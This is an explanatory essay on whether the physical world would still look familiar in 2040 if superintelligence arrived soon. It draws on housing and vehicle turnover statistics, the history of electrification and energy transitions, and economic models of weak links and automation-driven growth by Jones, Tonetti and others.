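# Would a world transformed by superintelligence still look like today's? The forecasting case for slow physical change

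## What would it mean for the world to look materially similar after superintelligence?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive work. People who expect it within a decade or two disagree about how much it would change the physical world. Some think that a visitor from 2026 would recognise most of a city in 2040, including its houses, roads, courts and morning commute. Others think that robots and automated factories would multiply so fast that the visitor would recognise very little. The two camps often agree about how capable AI will become but disagree about how quickly everything else can change in response.

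A place counts as materially similar if most of its buildings, infrastructure, vehicles, institutions and daily routines would be familiar to that visitor. The word "superintelligence" does not imply robots or factories, since such a system could run entirely in data centres and act on the world through screens and hired workers. The word now also has a political use. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order which, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". In a federal document, the phrase can therefore refer to any AI. The order binds only the executive branch, as Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* explains, and it gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition.

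Physical capital means machines, buildings, vehicles, power plants and other lasting equipment that people use in production. Its growth is easiest to grasp as a doubling time. A quantity that grows at a continuous rate g is e^(gt) times its original size after t years, so it doubles in ln 2 / g, or about 0.693/g, years. At 3% a year, that is about 23 years. Doubling every year requires a continuous rate of 69%, equivalent to 100% growth compounded once a year. (For a rate r compounded annually, the doubling time is 0.693/ln(1 + r).) Over the 14 years from 2026 to 2040, an economy would grow to about 1.5 times its original size at 3% annual growth, 39 times at 30%, and more than 16,000 times if it doubled every year.

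A conditional forecast is a prediction of what will happen if some event occurs. For example, someone who thinks superintelligence will never arrive can still accept that "if superintelligence arrives in 2030, most homes in Leeds in 2040 will have been built before then."

### Three speeds of change

AI capabilities, society and the physical world can each change at a different pace. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, the George Mason University economist Tyler Cowen (2026) said that people will in essence have to rebuild every human institution. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that matches people across most tasks.) London's buildings could stay the same even if, as Cowen supposed might happen, two-thirds of the city's well-schooled, rule-following professionals lost their place over 20 or 25 years.

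A city's appearance can also change greatly without any new form of intelligence. Cowen's own example is Paris, where Haussmann tore down most of the medieval quarters in the nineteenth century and laid out boulevards. And old rules can persist after the conditions around them change. *We Need to Recognize How Profoundly Different The AGI Future Will Be*, an Am I Stronger Yet essay about a world in which robots could build as much housing as anyone wanted, allows that restrictive zoning laws "might outlast even poverty". So a forecast that "everything will change" or "nothing will change" is hard to assess until the forecaster says which kind of change they mean.

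### The case for slow physical change

The strongest version of the slow view accepts that superintelligence will arrive soon. Suppose that by 2030 an AI can design a better house, railway or power station than any living engineer. The existing ones would still be standing the next morning. Uncaged Minds' blog post *To What Extent Is Intelligence the Bottleneck?* makes the point most plainly, arguing that perfect designs for buildings, transit networks and factories would still run into existing infrastructure and construction timelines. Owners replace such things when they wear out or when replacement pays, and many buildings last for generations.

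Cowen gives a reason to expect the gap between AI and the rest of the world to widen as AI improves. In an *Economist* article excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025), he argued that the better AI gets, the more the weaknesses of the other factors of production limit output. If thinking becomes abundant, the remaining constraints could include energy, data, regulation and "institutional sluggishness". In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) adds that sectors with slow productivity growth tend to take up a larger share of an economy over time, which economists call the Baumol-Bowen cost disease. A big part of American output therefore already comes from governmental or subsidised sectors, which he expects to adopt AI late or use it badly.

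One can hold this view while being very confident about the technology. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer and the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, put the chance of general superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90% in a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. But he doubted that intelligence alone solves every problem, because some require access to the physical world. The written summary of the interview says that integrating AI into physical systems takes decades. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, Ball says only that diffusion (the spread of a technology into everyday use) and firms' equipment upgrade cycles will take "considerable amounts of time".

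That vagueness matters for 2040. Ball was arguing against stories in which AI takes over the world overnight, and such a change over 14 years is much harder to rule out. He also expected AI to be connected to far more physical systems within 20 years. Cowen told his audience at DeepMind that the United States took 40 years to distribute electricity well. He thought strong AI would need less time than that, though more than a year or two. These arguments make an unrecognisable 2028 very unlikely, but they are much weaker evidence against an unrecognisable 2040.

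### The case for an unrecognisable world

*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes the opposing claim that the world becomes unrecognisable a few years after AI takes over AI research. It quotes the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who expects a population of superhuman AI agents to develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology "a year or two into this process". In another interview with Wiblin, Cotra saw a "pretty good chance" that the world of 2050 will differ from today's as much as today's differs from that of hunter-gatherers.

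Epoch's staff divide the argument into two claims. They find it quite plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it did all the research on itself. The second claim is that enough brilliant AI workers could build such technologies in a couple of years. Epoch's staff object that almost nobody has worked out how hard the technologies are to build. They suggest picking one technology, stating exactly what the AI can do, and then estimating the time and resources it would need.

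Steve Newman gives the fast view a fuller mechanism in Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*. Newman often argues that people overestimate AI's near-term effects, which makes him a useful witness. His case turns on a threshold. Earlier inventions suited some uses and not others, so workers whose jobs disappeared could move to jobs that no machine did. Once AI can learn new work faster than people can retrain, that escape closes. What he calls the Unrecognizable Age would then need three things together:

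- AI that can do pretty much anything people can do, including work that calls for judgement and taste;
- robots that are about as good as people at physical tasks;
- advances in materials and manufacturing that widen what anyone can make.

Superintelligence, by definition, provides only the AI, not the robots or the materials. Newman expects it to speed up work on both, and a defender of the slow view can accept that. The disagreement is over whether that work would then take two years or forty.

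Newman also grants the usual obstacles, such as regulation, politics and new bottlenecks, but thinks they hold only "for a while". To show how they might be overcome, he imagines ten thousand robots landing in 2055 with mining and manufacturing equipment on the asteroid Ceres, where no permits apply and nobody's job is at stake. The robots double in number every year, reaching about ten million in 2065. Better materials and fusion power then cut the doubling time to six months, and there are ten trillion robots by 2075. By then Ceres also houses ten trillion digital minds, whose research effort is roughly a million times that of humans today.

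The arithmetic is right, but the yearly doubling is Newman's assumption, as he more or less says. The date matters just as much. His robots land fifteen years after 2040, and he expects AI to cross the threshold in "a matter of decades", so one of the most vivid statements of the fast view contains no prediction about 2040. The robots also don't need planning permission, because nobody lives on the asteroid, but for the same reason their growth need not change any street on Earth at first.

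As further support, Newman points out that the percentage growth rate of the world economy has risen over two thousand years. A reader commented on the essay that output since 1950 looks like ordinary exponential growth on a logarithmic scale. That is a fair objection to inferring an imminent take-off from the growth curve, but it does not address the argument about the threshold.

### Tests for 2040

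"Familiar" and "unrecognisable" are subjective, so a forecaster can stretch either word after the fact. Five measurements would make that harder. The cut-offs below are conventions, and a result between them would mean a partly changed world.

| Measured in 2040, for a named place | Materially similar | Transformed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of occupied homes built since 2026 | Under a quarter | Over half |
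| Vehicles on the road | Mostly cars, vans and lorries that a driver from 2026 would know, even if software drives them | Mostly types that did not exist in 2026, or very little road traffic |
| Energy use per person | Between half and twice the 2026 level | At least five times the 2026 level |
| Hours of paid work per adult | At least two-thirds of the 2026 level | Under a third of the 2026 level |
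| How laws are made | Legislators and their staff write, dispute and amend bills | Legislators approve AI drafts that they rarely alter |

The results could easily disagree, and averaging them would hide the disagreement. A town might keep nearly all its houses while most of its adults stopped working for pay. It makes sense to record household energy use separately from a country's total, because data centres and automated factories in a distant desert could multiply the total while households used the same amount as now.

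Lawmaking is the hardest of the five to observe. The Am I Stronger Yet essay imagines prime ministers and legislators who keep their posts while AI assistants with an excellent track record prepare every option and recommend one. The chamber would look the same from the public gallery, so detecting the change would require counting how often members reject or rewrite what the AI proposes. The change has already begun in a small way. Ball told Wiblin that young government staffers draft statutes with language models, often on personal accounts, though he thought a model simply told to write a statute would still do it badly.

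Gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything an economy produces in a year, is a bad single test of whether the world looks materially similar. Epoch AI points out that we could not tell from even a hundredfold rise in world GDP whether people had spread to the stars. Epoch also quotes a claim that an economy could have full automation and growth that is explosive "in every intuitive sense" while measured real GDP growth fell.

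Real GDP growth can slow even as factories double their output every year, because it is roughly the growth of each kind of output weighted by its share of spending. In an invented economy, half of spending goes on manufactured goods, whose output grows 5% a year, and half on personal services, whose output grows 1%, so GDP grows 3%. If robots then double the output of goods every year, but prices collapse until goods take only 1% of spending, GDP growth falls to about 2%, which is 1% of 100% plus 99% of 1%.

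GDP can also mislead in the other direction, because a boom in software or financial services raises it without changing how the world looks. In the scenario *A history of the future, 2025-2040*, sceptics at Bay Area parties make a similar point, saying that "post-scarcity software isn't the same as post-scarcity everything".

### Two routes to a familiar 2040

The world could pass all five tests because superintelligence came late or never came. It could also pass them because superintelligence came early and the physical world lagged behind. The probability of a familiar 2040 is the sum of the two:

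P(familiar) = P(late) × P(familiar, given late) + P(early) × P(familiar, given early)

Two people can make nearly the same forecast from very different beliefs about superintelligence. Say both give a 90% chance that the world will look familiar in 2040 if superintelligence arrives late. One thinks a late arrival is 60% likely and gives a familiar world only a 20% chance if it arrives early, so her overall forecast is 62%. The other thinks a late arrival is only 10% likely but gives a familiar world a 60% chance even if it arrives early, so his is 63%. A survey that asked only about 2040 would show almost no difference between them. But if an AI breakthrough next year made an early arrival more likely, her forecast should fall sharply while his should barely change.

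Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil defend the late route. In a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel that opens with a chapter titled "AGI will take another 3 decades", they questioned the whole idea of an intelligence explosion. Besiroglu compared the phrase to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion".

But late superintelligence does not guarantee a familiar world either. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation and not a prediction, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarizes the scenario as having only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s and "economic growth roughly doubling every year". (That phrase could mean that the economy doubles each year or that its growth rate does, which are very different.) On this account,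 AI well short of superintelligence would be enough to make the world fail the test of working hours.

The early route is more contested because it requires the slow view's constraints to hold for as long as a decade, even as the most capable engineers, planners and negotiators in history try to overcome them.

As of October 2026 superintelligence in the technical sense has not arrived, and software is well ahead of robots. In May, Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 458* (2026) that AI systems are likely to improve much faster than people expect, and that it is time to plan for systems that may eventually build themselves. Clark co-founded the AI company Anthropic, so he has both inside knowledge and a stake. In July, Cowen described a job advertisement from a think tank, the Institute for Progress, for one person who would use AI agents to do the work of a whole think tank. He guessed that the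 tools available then could probably already manage it. He was much less definite about robots, saying "you can debate" when good humanoid ones will arrive. He expected people to gather most of the real-world data for AI even after they do.

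## How fast has the physical world changed in the past?

The share of homes built since 2026 is the easiest of the five tests for 2040 to forecast, because homes last a long time and governments count how many are built and demolished each year. Similar counts exist for cars and power plants. Economists call the gradual replacement of old homes, cars and plants with new ones stock turnover, and they can forecast it from the yearly counts with a short formula.

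### Stock turnover

Suppose that each year builders add a fraction a of the existing stock of homes and a fraction d disappears. The whole stock then grows by a factor of 1 + a − d a year, while the homes that stood at the start dwindle by a factor of 1 − d. After t years, those original homes make up this share of the total:

((1 − d) / (1 + a − d))^t

If a rich country adds new homes equal to 1% of its housing stock each year and loses 0.2%, to use round numbers, 87% of its homes in 2040 would already have been standing in 2026. For half of the homes in 2040 to have been built after 2026, builders would have to add about 5% of the stock each year instead of 1%.

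Demolition hardly affects the answer. The formula assumes that new and old homes are equally likely to disappear, so a higher d shrinks both groups by the same proportion. *Components of Inventory Change* (Eggers and Moumen, 2020), a study for the US housing department, found that loss rates actually rise with age. But only 0.2% of homes disappear each year, so the 87% would barely change even if every home lost were old.

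England gained a net 203,690 dwellings in the year to March 2026, according to the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Housing supply* (2026). Builders added 186,640 new homes, and most of the other additions came from turning offices and other buildings into homes. Only 4,240 dwellings were demolished. The official *Dwelling stock estimates, England* (2026) put the total stock at 25.83 million in March 2025. The stock has grown by between 0.57% and 1.02% every year since 2001, a period that included a housing boom, a financial crisis and a pandemic.

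The United States builds a little faster. The U.S. Census Bureau estimates that builders completed 1,497,800 homes in 2025. Factory-made homes bring the total to 1.6 million, according to *1.600 million Total Housing Completions in 2025 including Manufactured Homes*, from the housing newsletter calculatedrisk. The country had an average of 148.1 million homes that year, according to FRED's *Housing Inventory Estimate*, a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

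The rate at which the United States loses homes depends on what counts as a loss. Emrath (2016), in *Data Imply Most Homes Last More Than a Century*, reported that 98.8% of the homes of 2011 were still there two years later, a loss of 0.6% a year. But Eggers and Moumen found that about half of the homes that went missing between 2015 and 2017 might come back, for instance because someone was using them for business or storage. Demolition, fire and natural disasters destroyed 325,200 of 134.8 million homes over those two years, or 0.12% a year. At either rate, the forecast is that 86% of homes in 2040 will be old homes.

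Cars wear out much sooner. S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025) reports 289 million light vehicles in the United States, a little over 16 million new registrations in 2024, and a scrappage rate of 4.5% a year.

The United States had 1,281 gigawatts (GW) of large-scale power plant capacity at the end of 2025, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States*. The agency reports that developers added 53 GW that year (*New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high*, 2026) and owners retired only 4.6 GW (*Retirement delays of U.S. electric generating capacity may continue in 2026*, 2026).

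| Stock | Added per year (a) | Removed per year (d) | Share in 2040 that predates 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwellings, England | 0.8% | 0.02% | 89% |
| Homes, United States | 1.1% | 0.12% | 86% |
| Power capacity, United States | 4.1% | 0.4% | 57% |
| Cars and light trucks, United States | 5.5% | 4.5% | 45% |

The figure for cars is too high, because owners scrap old cars long before new ones. If owners scrapped only cars from before 2026, those cars would make up about a third of the fleet in 2040. The figure for power plants could be too low or too high. The 53 GW includes 15 GW of batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it, and leaving them out raises the old share to about two-thirds. But developers plan to add 86 GW in 2026, while owners plan to retire nearly 11 GW. If those rates continued, the old share would fall to 40%.

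Turnover makes change possible, but replacements can be much like what they replace. Most American cars in 2040 will have been built after 2026 even if nothing unusual happens, and a driver from 2026 might recognise all of them. Replacement also takes time. If a radically new vehicle went on sale in 2032 and accounted for every sale from then on, at about 16 million a year, it would make up only around 40% of the fleet by 2040.

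### Electric factories and new fuels

Thomas Edison's first central power stations opened in London and New York in 1882. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David reports that by 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50%. Cowen is referring to this history when he says the United States needed 40 years to distribute electricity well.

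David attributes the delay to factory layout. In a steam-powered plant, one big engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Many of the first owners to electrify replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. The larger gains came once each machine had its own motor, because engineers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in lighter single-storey buildings. That usually required a new factory, and owners had little reason to abandon an old one that still worked. Productivity growth in American manufacturing picked up only in the 1920s, and David links about half of the acceleration to the spread of electric motors.

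Engineers had to learn how to design an electric factory, and owners had to find it worthwhile to build one. A superintelligence might work out the design very quickly, but thinking alone could not make it worthwhile to scrap an old plant that still worked.

Energy transitions have been even slower. Vaclav Smil's *Energy Transitions* (2010) dates each one from when a fuel first supplied 5% of the world's primary energy, meaning energy before it is converted into electricity or other forms. Coal reached 5% around 1840 and 50% around 1900. Oil reached 5% around 1915 and took about 60 years to reach 40%. Natural gas reached 5% around 1930 and took more than 50 years to reach 25%.

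The American power grid has changed at a similar pace. Coal fell from 52% of generation in 1990 to 17% in 2025, while gas rose from 12% to about 40%, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration. Wind and large-scale solar grew from under 1% in 2005 to 17% in 2025, according to agency data reported in OK Energy Today's *Wind/solar generated 17% of US electricity in 2025* (2026).

Individual countries have sometimes changed much faster. France got less than a tenth of its electricity from nuclear reactors in 1974, when its government decided on a large building programme, and about three-quarters by 1990. Smil's figures also describe shares, and a fuel's total use can grow while its share falls. The world burns several times as much coal today as it did in 1900, when coal was the dominant fuel.

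### Wartime America and modern China

American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944. Output doubled four times in four years, the same pace Newman imagines for his robots on Ceres. Shipyards took around eight months to build each of the first Liberty ships, a standard design of cargo vessel, but the average later fell to about six weeks.

Much of this came from converting existing industry to make new products. Carmakers stopped making civilian cars in early 1942 and produced tanks, engines and bombers instead. Steel output, on which nearly everything else depended, rose by only about a third between 1940 and 1944. The whole economy grew by about three-quarters in real terms, a doubling time of roughly five years. It also had plenty of slack, since more than 14% of the workforce was unemployed in 1940. An annual doubling in one product from a small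 base is therefore poor evidence that an entire economy could do the same.

The war effort also took workers and materials away from housing, so the streets where most Americans lived changed less than usual during one of the fastest industrial expansions in the country's history. Builders started about 700,000 homes in 1941 but only about 140,000 in 1944.

China's build-out since 1990 was slower at its peak but far broader, and it has lasted for decades. The urban population grew from about 300 million in 1990 to about 940 million in 2024, an increase of nearly twice the population of the United States. Electricity generation rose about sixteenfold over the same period. It more than quadrupled between 2000 and 2014 alone, a doubling time of under seven years. China opened its first 350 km/h railway, from Beijing to Tianjin, in 2008, and had about 48,000 kilometres of high-speed line by the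 end of 2024. Smil calculated that China used more cement from 2011 to 2013 than the United States did in the twentieth century.

Much of urban China would be hard to recognise for a visitor from 1990. This change happened without superintelligence, but it required hundreds of millions of workers to move from farms to cities, investment that for many years exceeded 40% of GDP, and a state that controlled the land. Even so, energy use per person rose only about three-and-a-half to five times over more than three decades, depending on how one counts, whereas the cut-off for a transformed 2040 is a fivefold rise in 14 years.

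China and wartime America were also mostly making more of what engineers already knew how to make, while David's factory owners were reorganising production around a machine that nobody fully understood how to use. A superintelligent economy could match the pace of China and wartime America if it was mainly building more solar panels, railways and flats. For products that do not exist yet, the slow electrification of factories is the closer precedent, unless AI can also shorten the learning.

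### Two forty-year periods in a rich country

In 1900 the United States had about 8,000 registered cars, and horses still did most of the hauling in its cities. By 1940 there were more than 27 million cars. Electricity had spread from a few per cent of homes to about 80%, and more than 80% had a radio.

People's visible surroundings changed much less from 1985 to 2025. A typical American household in 1985 already had a car, a refrigerator, a telephone and a television. By 2025 about nine in ten adults carried a smartphone, but they drove at similar speeds along mostly the same roads, and airliners were no faster. Robert Gordon makes this contrast at length in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). His account of physical surroundings largely holds, though he arguably gives too little weight to what people do on their screens, which has changed routines such as how they work, shop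 and meet partners.

Housing statistics show the same pattern. The number of occupied American homes rose from about 16 million in 1900 to about 35 million in 1940, so homes from 1900 could have made up at most 46% of the 1940 total. The housing stock grew from about 100 million in 1985 to 148 million in 2025, so homes from before 1985 could still make up as much as two-thirds of it. Between 1900 and 1940, electricians also wired many of the older houses and plumbers put in bathrooms, changes the turnover formula doesn't count.

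Between 1900 and 1940, American builders increased the number of homes by about 2% a year without robots, as the population grew from 76 million to 132 million. At that rate, about a quarter of the homes of 2040 would be new, which is the point where a place stops counting as materially similar under the housing test.

### When do past rates still apply?

Economic conditions can slow building without changing how fast a crew can put up a house, so present building rates are not technical speed limits. In November 2026, British housebuilding was shrinking at its fastest rate in almost a year. LBC's *UK housebuilding slump deepens as demand for new developments slips* (2026) reports that builders surveyed cited weaker demand, low consumer confidence and high costs, and that an economist at the firm behind the survey also cited rising interest rates.

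The same is true of cars. The average American passenger car was 8.9 years old in 2000 and 14.5 in 2025, according to transport department data in SlashGear's *The Average Lifespan Of Automobiles On The Road Is Increasing* (2026). S&P analysts quoted in Kelley Blue Book's *Average Car Now 12.8 Years Old* attribute the latest rise in the whole fleet's average age to high prices, which encourage owners to repair the cars they have. Mobility Global's *U.S. Vehicle Sales Unlikely to Regain Pre-Pandemic Levels This Decade* (2026) forecasts sales of 16.1 million vehicles in 2026. There would be little reason to trust that forecast if automated factories made cars at a tenth of today's price.

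A simple economic rule helps identify which stocks could turn over quickly. Replacing a working machine saves money when buying and running a new one costs less than just running the old one. American coal plants faced a similar situation after 2008, when cheap gas and efficient gas turbines undercut them, and they ran less and earned less. If AI made equipment much cheaper, many more machines would be worth replacing. Houses are less likely to be worth replacing, because an old house costs little to keep once its owner has paid for it.

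Cheap labour would not guarantee demand either. If half of England's homes in 2040 were new and demolition stayed at its present level, the country would have about twice as many homes as it has now, and it is hard to see who would live in them. To reach half while keeping the total number of homes level, people would have to demolish and replace about 920,000 old ones a year, which is about five times the current number of new builds and more than 200 times the current number of demolitions. Robots could do the work and planners could approve it, but the occupants would still have to want it. Some surely would if a far better house cost almost nothing, but nobody has good evidence on how many.

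A delay before construction speeds up raises the required building rate further. Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2030 and cheap robotic construction follows in 2033, with building at the ordinary 1% a year until then. For half the homes to be new by 2040, builders would have to add about 9% of the stock in each of the remaining seven years. For a quarter to be new, they would have to add only about 3% a year. Housing therefore strongly supports the view that most homes will not be new by then, but gives much weaker support to the view that a city will not look noticeably different.

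Slow replacement is also weak evidence about how large a new economy could grow alongside the old one. Two ageing gas plants in California, at Alamitos and Huntington Beach, were due to close in 2020 and then in 2023, but they stayed open to support the grid even though developers had built more efficient units on the same sites. In 2025 the US Department of Energy issued emergency orders that kept several coal plants running. If American generating capacity grew tenfold by 2040 and no plant closed, today's plants would make up a tenth of the total.

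A forecaster who predicted in 1990 that Shanghai's waterfront would stay the same would have been right about only one side of the Huangpu river. The banks and hotels along the Bund, on the west side, mostly date from before 1940 and look much as they did in 1990. Pudong, on the east side, was mainly warehouses, low housing and farmland in 1990, when the Chinese government opened it to large-scale development. It now has some of the tallest buildings in the world.

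## Do the tasks machines cannot yet do hold back everything else?

AI could make designing a district like Pudong almost free, but if building it still took as many electricians and crane operators as before, the number of new towers would hardly change. William Baumol pointed out in the 1960s that when some industries improve much faster than others, the slow ones come to limit the growth of the whole economy. The cost disease that Cowen invokes is one consequence.

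The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* illustrates this with an economy that does only two things, writing think-pieces and constructing buildings. AI makes writing 100 times faster and does nothing for construction. Because think-pieces are a poor substitute for buildings, people who have plenty to read bid up the price of buildings instead, and the economy might only double in size. The essay's real-world examples of this cost disease are health care and education, which took a growing share of people's incomes as televisions and food became cheap. The essay dates from the time of GPT-4, and some of its doubts about AI's technical prospects have held up poorly, but this argument doesn't depend on them.

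### The weak-link formula

A weak link is a task that is essential to production but improves slowly, so it limits the gain from improving everything else. How much it limits the gain depends on how easily people can use something else instead. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one thing becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, people use about σ% more of it relative to the other. At σ = 0, they need the two in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At σ = 1, they keep spending the same share of their money on each. Below 1, they spend a smaller share on whatever becomes cheaper, and Baumol's argument applies.

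Suppose that total output Y combines two groups of tasks, X and Z, with constant weights a and b:

Y^ρ = aX^ρ + bZ^ρ, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative. In a competitive market, the share of total costs that goes to X is s = aX^ρ / Y^ρ, and the Z term accounts for the other 1 − s. Now let machines do the X tasks for nothing and in unlimited amounts. As X grows without limit, X^ρ shrinks to zero, because ρ is negative. Only the Z term remains, so the new output satisfies Y_new^ρ = (1 − s)Y^ρ. Raising both sides to the power 1/ρ gives:

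Y_new / Y = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5 this equals 1/(1 − s). Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so free and unlimited software would add only about 2%. The same formula gives The Gradient's doubling if writing starts as half of the economy. Unlimited writing would then multiply output by 2, and a hundredfold increase would multiply it by 1.98.

| Share of costs that becomes free | Output multiplied by, at σ = 0.3 | At σ = 0.5 | At σ = 0.8 |
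|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| 30% | 1.17 | 1.43 | 4.2 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 160,000 |

The gain in output therefore depends heavily on σ. If 30% of the economy became free, output would rise by 43% at σ = 0.5 but would more than quadruple at σ = 0.8.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. They cite studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines, including a review of many estimates that favours 0.3 and newer work that finds 0.4 to 0.7. They treat these as upper bounds, because firms in the data could also automate new tasks, which makes substitution look easier than it is for a fixed set of tasks. They also note that the share of American business income going to computers rose to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing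 power has grown enormously. This is good evidence that σ has been below 1, but much weaker evidence about what σ would be in an economy where a third of the work cost nothing, because nobody has observed such an economy.

Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to cognitive work. Labour receives about two-thirds of GDP, and they assume that half of that pays for work a person could do remotely on a computer. Making this third of the economy free and unlimited would raise GDP by about 19% at σ = 0.3. In their January slides, they used σ = 0.5 and got 50%. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), written by the managing editor of the journal that published a related essay by Jones, reports another version, in which automating half of all inputs adds 19%, the result the formula gives at σ = 0.2.

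These are one-off gains, but they could still be large compared with ordinary growth. A 50% gain spread over ten years would add about four percentage points to annual growth, tripling the usual American rate.

The formula also leaves out a large effect, because it holds the output of the other tasks fixed even though displaced workers could move into them. Suppose these workers and their equipment did move, and were as productive as the workers and equipment already there. Output of those tasks would rise by a factor of 1/(1 − s), and the total gain would become (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ)). For free cognitive work at σ = 0.3, that is a gain of 78% instead of 19%. The true gain is probably between the two, since an accountant can't become an electrician immediately but may well do so by 2040.

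### Seventy years of automation

To study how weak links have affected growth so far, Jones and Tonetti divide production into a fixed list of tasks. Firms give each task to workers or machines, whichever cost less. The two cost the same when a firm switches, so the switch itself doesn't raise productivity. Productivity rises afterwards because machines improve faster than people. They suggest that a graduate without a computer is probably not much better at writing essays than a graduate was in 1950. They estimate that in American private business, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs.

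No statistical agency records what fraction of tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated them in each decade. By this measure, which the economists call "heroic", machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Slightly under 2% of the remaining tasks moved to machines each year.

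They then calculate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. (Total factor productivity is output relative to the combined amount of labour and capital used to produce it.) Better machines would have kept speeding up the same third of tasks while the other two-thirds held output back.

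The 87% estimate of how much past growth came from automation is uncertain. It falls to 57% with σ at 0.1 and rises to 134% with σ at 0.5, meaning that productivity would have declined had automation stopped. For individual industries, where the experiment stops automation in 1987, the loss ranges from 20% in computers to 57% in motor vehicles. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's summary of a seminar the two economists gave in February, puts the contribution at around half.

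The figures from ChatGPT matter even more. If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, the estimated advantage of machines over people drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The exact numbers may therefore be wrong, but the qualitative point still holds, because weak links must limit growth on a fixed set of tasks whenever σ is below 1.

### Simulated growth to 2040

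Jones and Tonetti next model a feedback loop in which higher output funds more research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research itself. They simulate this loop from 2020 under two assumptions about how fast machines improve. In the first, machines everywhere continue to improve at the pace of private business as a whole. In the second, they improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where their advantage over people has grown by 9.5 percentage points a year.

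| Simulation | Growth in income per person at the start | In 2040 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, January, main path | 1.4% | 1.8% | 2.4% in 2060 |
| Jones and Tonetti, March, past pattern continues | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.5% by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, March, all machines improve like computers | 4.2% | 9.6% | Infinite income before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

On the slow path, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had never accelerated. It makes almost no difference to the next 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people keep 3% of them forever. On the fast path, income in 2040 is 2.4 times what the old trend would have produced.

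*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), the slides of a talk in May, presents revised simulations. The fast path, now called "Moore's Law Everywhere", starts at 4.7% growth and reaches 7.3% in 2030 and 13.0% in 2040. The slow path barely changed, with 2.3% growth in 2040. The blogger Bayesian Investor, replying to Jones in July 2026, also gives 13% for the fastest path in 2040, which matches the slides but not the March paper. At 13% a year, income doubles in a little under six years, which would be extraordinary for a rich country but still far from doubling every year.

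The fast path should already have begun, but American income per person has not grown at a steady 4% or 5% since 2020. If the whole economy behaved like the computer industry starting in 2026, growth in 2040 would be roughly what the simulation shows for 2034, or about 7 to 8% in the March version.

Whether growth eventually explodes depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ, which measures how strongly the loop amplifies itself. From their data, they approximate it as:

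Φ ≈ (annual improvement of people at their tasks + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / growth rate of total output

If Φ is above 1, growth accelerates without limit. For the computer industry, Φ is about 2. For private business, the formula gives (0.5% + 1.43 × 1.7%) / 3%, or just under 1, so an automation rate of 1.8% instead of 1.7% would raise it above 1. But we can't infer much about 2040 from whether Φ is above 1. The January version had a Φ of 1.40, and a rough calculation still put infinite income 178 years away.

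In the essay that shares its title with the talk, Jones considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will accelerate growth, but argues that the large gains must wait until machines have removed the vast majority of weak links. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electrification, antibiotics and the internet arrived. Someone with a desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but is not 100 million times as productive. Even so, Jones told an audience in February that he expected AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

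### Earlier automation and faster research

Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, and disagrees with Jones and Tonetti mostly about when machines will take over physical work. Jones and Tonetti list jobs that people seem likely to keep for at least several decades, such as helping a dementia patient through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 machines will outdo people at any of these jobs that economic growth requires. In the model, this prediction changes the automation rate but not σ.

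This reply is partly persuasive. The model's data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI systems that can learn many kinds of work had much effect on production, and an average over seventy years could easily miss a break in the trend. The evidence for 2030 is thinner. It relies heavily on a chart from METR, a research organisation, showing the length of computer tasks that AI can complete. Bayesian Investor simply claims that the pattern will extend to physical tasks.

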